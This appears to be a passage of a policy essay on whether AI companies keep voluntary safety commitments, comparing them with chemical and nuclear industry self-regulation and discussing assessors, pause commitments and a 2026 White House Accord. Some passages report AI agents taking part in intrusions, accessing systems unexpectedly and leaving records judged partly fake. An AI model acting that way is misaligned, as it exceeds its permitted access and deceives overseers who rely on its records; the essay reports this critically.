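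These terms come close to the state attorneys general's request in December 2025 for auditors who could publish without a company's approval. OpenAI's power to ask for delays could matter a lot if an assessor finds a problem shortly before a launch. Both companies also chose their assessors and can presumably stop inviting them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's first agreement on the test intrusions ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides agreed, although the company said it would give METR as much time as it needed.

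Access to records may not be enough either. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. METR also judged that 7% of the records it examined were fake. If that is right, an assessor who only reads what the models wrote could miss what they did, so assessors also need to talk to engineers and check the systems directly.

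### Anthropic's dropped pause commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. The new version dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if the company could not give enough assurance that its models were safe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. He described it as part of a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He argued that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. On that view, pausing alone would reduce Anthropic's influence and might leave less careful companies in the lead. Anthropic says it would support an industry-wide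 slowdown if others could verify it.

The argument about influence has some merit, because pausing alone would hurt a company and competitors might take its customers. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company. The argument is also hard for outsiders to test, because it can justify almost any decision that keeps the company in the lead. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", one of several items that Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

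Anthropic has slowed parts of its work without a binding commitment to do so. Anthropic reports that in April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, after faults began appearing faster than staff could fix them. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. After the July incidents, it suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. These measures must have involved some sacrifice, but Anthropic could start and end them as it liked, and outsiders learned of most of them afterwards.

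Anthropic changed its rule openly, whereas the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of keeping a rule on paper and not following it. SB 53 allows a company to revise its framework but not to violate it. Because the law enforces whatever a company writes down, it gives companies a reason to promise less, though the promises they do make may well be more reliable. Calvin complains that Anthropic has also written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended that document on grounds of flexibility too.

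On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to accelerate. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

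People with such different aims presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, but they can more easily agree that it has been inconsistent. The accusation carried extra weight because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei had already answered much the same charge in his reply to Calvin. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict limits on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model, support for SB 53 and a dispute with the US military, and argued that they far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

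### Anthropic's limits on military use

The dispute with the military is the strongest item on Amodei's list. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier's products out of defence work. Unlike most objectors, the Pentagon was using its power to make an AI company restrict its product less. Anthropic kept its limits and went to court.

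The government has a serious argument: a military must know its tools will work in an emergency, and many people would rather have elected officials than a software company decide how a country fights. Anthropic can reply that a supplier is free to decide what it will sell, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. That reply is stronger against the designation of Anthropic as a security risk than against a decision to end the contract. Losing a customer is an ordinary result of disagreeing over terms, but the designation may drive away other customers who had no objection to the terms.

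In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The California ruling covered only the parallel designation, so it did not lift the Pentagon's.

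On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, and no decision on a rehearing has become public since.

The majority's reasoning could apply to every developer, not only Anthropic, because all of them can influence their models by retraining them or changing what the models refuse to do. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI would want a company to do so if it discovered a dangerous fault. If the ruling stands, a developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon will have a reason to keep fewer limits of its own, or at least not to insist on them.

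Anthropic's decisions to keep its limits on military use but not its pause commitments can be reconciled, because keeping each rule carried different risks. The military limits restrict what one customer can do with Claude, and by keeping them Anthropic risked defence contracts and a fight with the government. The pause commitments restricted Anthropic itself, and keeping them could have meant losing its place among the leading developers, on which Amodei says its whole strategy depends. Anthropic has shown that it will accept serious consequences to keep a rule, but it has not yet had to show that it would give up that place for one.

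## Evidence on when industry self-regulation works

Chemical companies and nuclear power operators promised to regulate themselves decades before AI companies did. Researchers have compared some of those promises with records of pollution and inspections. Outsiders can rarely do this for AI because much of the evidence stays inside the company, as the disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules showed.

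### Persuasion backed by penalties

The best-known theory of how regulators should combine persuasion and punishment comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator should normally start by persuading a company, become stricter only if the company doesn't cooperate, and become more lenient again if it starts to. They pictured these responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, the loss of the company's licence.

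A regulator usually can't tell in advance why a company broke a rule. If it punishes everyone, it wastes money, angers companies that would have fixed the problem after a phone call, and may teach them to hide the next one. If it relies on persuasion alone, companies that care only about profit will ignore it. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, the regulator learns from each reply which kind of company it is dealing with. They also thought persuasion would work better if the regulator could ultimately impose severe penalties, because companies would have more reason to settle early.

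Ofcom roughly followed this pattern with Itai Tech, moving from an information notice to a fine. Italy's Garante started with a severe measure against ChatGPT and eased it once OpenAI cooperated. But the approach needs penalties that the regulator can enforce. Greece could fine Clearview but not collect the money, so it had no stronger penalty to threaten.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is illegal. California's SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding but doesn't require a regulator to approve it first, so a company can write a vague one.

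A related theory is that an industry will regulate itself if legislators credibly threaten to regulate it otherwise. One company's scandal can lead to new laws for the whole industry, so competitors share an interest in behaving better. However, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often bears the costs when self-regulation fails. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others. The threat of a law may lead an industry to write a code without giving any one company much reason to follow it.

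### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry, already only 30% in 1980, fell to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

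The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as reducing waste. But each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and reported the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

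King and Lenox studied whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the reports that American factories must file each year on their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and ran about a third of the facilities.

Simply adding up the pounds released would have been misleading, because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others and some factories are much bigger. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit that year:

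relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than its peers, and a drop in its score the next year counted as improvement. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's facilities.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had limited data, because only companies that joined or left after 1990 provided information about the programme's effect. The study is therefore decent evidence that membership didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

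Membership could do harm by creating what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If good and bad companies display the same badge, customers and campaigners find it harder to single out the bad ones. A dirty company could join for this protection and then make less effort.

There are more charitable readings. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, and non-members began improving faster after the programme started. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. And the study measured releases of toxic chemicals, so it can't show whether members became less likely to have a disaster like Bhopal.

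The nuclear power industry had more success, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The regulator may not explain the whole difference, because there were few nuclear operators and they faced little competition. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

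Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. But not all the changes increased outside scrutiny. The industry abolished the programme's Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006, according to *Environmental Ethics*, a critical essay.

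### When factories keep a promise to police themselves

Companies had to join Responsible Care as a condition of belonging to a trade association. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, instead studied promises that individual facilities made. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which sites improved their practices and compliance after committing to regulate themselves.

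Sites were more likely to keep their promises if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

Surveillance may have helped where explicit threats didn't because it makes it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, while a manager who makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away. Another possibility is that regulators threatened the sites with the worst problems, which would have struggled to improve anyway. Short and Toffel's results still fit responsive regulation reasonably well, provided the regulator has penalties available but rarely threatens to use them.

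These results are less encouraging for AI, because a formal objection often comes with a threat. If they carry over to AI companies, a safety promise that a company makes in reply to an attorney general is less reliable than one it makes when many people are watching but nobody is threatening it.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that sites which committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these sites. There was strong evidence of both effects at sites with clean records and none at sites with bad ones. A regulator could sensibly rely more on self-policing at a site with a clean record, but it worked worst at the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

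All this research comes from industries where a law already existed and companies had to report the pollution they released. Many AI companies are subject to neither a comparable law nor a reporting requirement. But anyone with an account can see a chatbot give a dangerous answer, while few people can measure what leaves a factory chimney. Bad publicity may therefore work faster on visible AI faults than it did on pollution, but it may work no better on what happens inside an AI laboratory.

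### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed test of AI companies' promises concerns eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more companies that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and rewarding people who report flaws. They were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

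Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

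The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple got 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to what they promised.

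Scores also varied widely between subjects:

| What the companies promised | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Label AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Many passed because they didn't make such models; the eight that did averaged 84% |

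(Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for model weights in one place, but the individual scores they describe imply 17%.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies mostly hadn't agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves in detail. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewards to people who report flaws, because people need to know about a reward for it to encourage reports.

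Some of the points also mean little. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, months before its chatbot guidelines leaked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but they may have done so anyway because these reports help advertise the models.

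The average covers only signatories, so it leaves out xAI, Perplexity, Character.AI, ByteDance and Clearview, which are among the companies that have resisted outsiders most.

Other scorecards measure different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to rate how openly developers describe things like their data, computing power and effects on society. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks experts to grade companies' safety work. In the summer 2025 edition, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got more than a D for its planning against existential risks. Anthropic's 80% and its C+ are compatible, because a company can keep most of a list of modest promises and still do too little.

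Scorecards based on public documents tend to reward companies that publish a lot, and METR's review of Anthropic showed that the published evidence can be too favourable. Scores also go out of date quickly, since a company can release several models or rewrite its safety policy before the next edition.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Trump administration secured its own set of promises on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Later reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the signatory instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

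The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding, which would back it with the threat of legal enforcement. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

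The Accord originally had no dates. The task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. The last column below suggests what each company could publish to show that it had kept its word:

| Deadline | Commitment | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can delay a release |
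| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, what it can examine, and whether it can publish without approval |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Specific steps with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, and the auditor's tests of them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is keeping the Accord | What the committee examined and what the company changed as a result |

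The controls are partly a response to the summer's intrusions. The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company could meet all these deadlines before an auditor finished examining any model, because the audits have no completion deadline. The promise about the board meeting is weaker still, since a company only has to "aim" to hold it.

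The Accord also requires much bigger changes from some signatories than from others. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside assessors, so hiring an auditor may change little for them. It could change a lot at SpaceX, if Grok's safety team was as small in 2025 as reported. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Wang and colleagues criticized the 2023 commitments for applying the same requirements to companies with very different businesses. They recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027. The best evidence that the Accord works would be if an auditor published a serious fault and the company delayed a product to fix it.

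### Three views of voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules say that companies can correct faults faster than the law can. A developer can change a model in days, while a legislature may take years and end up regulating an outdated product. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has called "unnecessary regulation" the "biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reported. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods and apply one policy in many countries. Companies have their own reason to fix bad products, since they need customers to trust them. At the White House in September, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. These arguments are most persuasive for faults that the company itself wants to fix, and speed matters less if a fix would lose it money or users.

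Others think voluntary rules can work, but only with legal backing and outside checks. Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, concluded from later research that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of advocates addressed to Trump in September 2026, praises the administration's efforts but says that the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models "must be public".

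Some companies also say they want a law. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would, among other things, turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company might sincerely want this and also prefer one law it helped design to many it didn't. Legal backing also has risks, because a government can use its power to weaken a company's safety rules, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

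Critics argue that voluntary rules mainly delay regulation. *Environmental Ethics* concedes that self-regulation can benefit the public and achieve part of what a law would, but says partial success is "not enough – not even remotely", because it leaves companies room for abuse. The history of Responsible Care gives critics some support, since the trade association behind it began in the 19th century to protect its members from harmful government regulation and remained strongly committed to keeping outsiders from intervening. Wang and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to voluntary commitments, warn that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

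It is hard to prove that a promise delayed a law, since nobody knows what legislators would have done without it. Voluntary rules can also lead to binding ones, as with SB 53, which builds on safety frameworks that several developers wrote before it required them. And a promise can outlast a government order. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies made in 2023.

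The three views lead to different predictions about what a company will do when an outsider objects:

| View | Speed | Scope | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies correct faults faster than law can | The product changes within days or weeks, whoever objects | The fix covers everyone affected, including people in countries that didn't complain | The fix lasts after the publicity fades |
| Voluntary rules need legal backing and outside checks | The company acts quickly if the objector can impose a penalty, and slowly or never if not | The fix goes as far as the law reaches and outsiders can check | The fix lasts as long as someone keeps checking |
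| Voluntary rules mainly delay regulation | An announcement comes quickly, especially when a new law is near, and the product changes later | The fix covers what made the news and spares what makes money | The company weakens the fix once the threat of a law has passed |

A fast announcement is consistent with all three views, so speed alone is weak evidence for any of them. Tests repeated some months later, like the ones reporters ran on Grok, are more useful, as are comparisons between countries. If a company makes the same change where no regulator could have forced it to, that supports the view that companies can be trusted to correct themselves. Praising a voluntary code while lobbying against a law with the same content strengthens the critics' case.

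Short and Toffel's results also suggest that companies that have often broken rules should be the least likely to keep a new promise, however quickly they make it. This prediction depends more on the company's history than on the objector's power.
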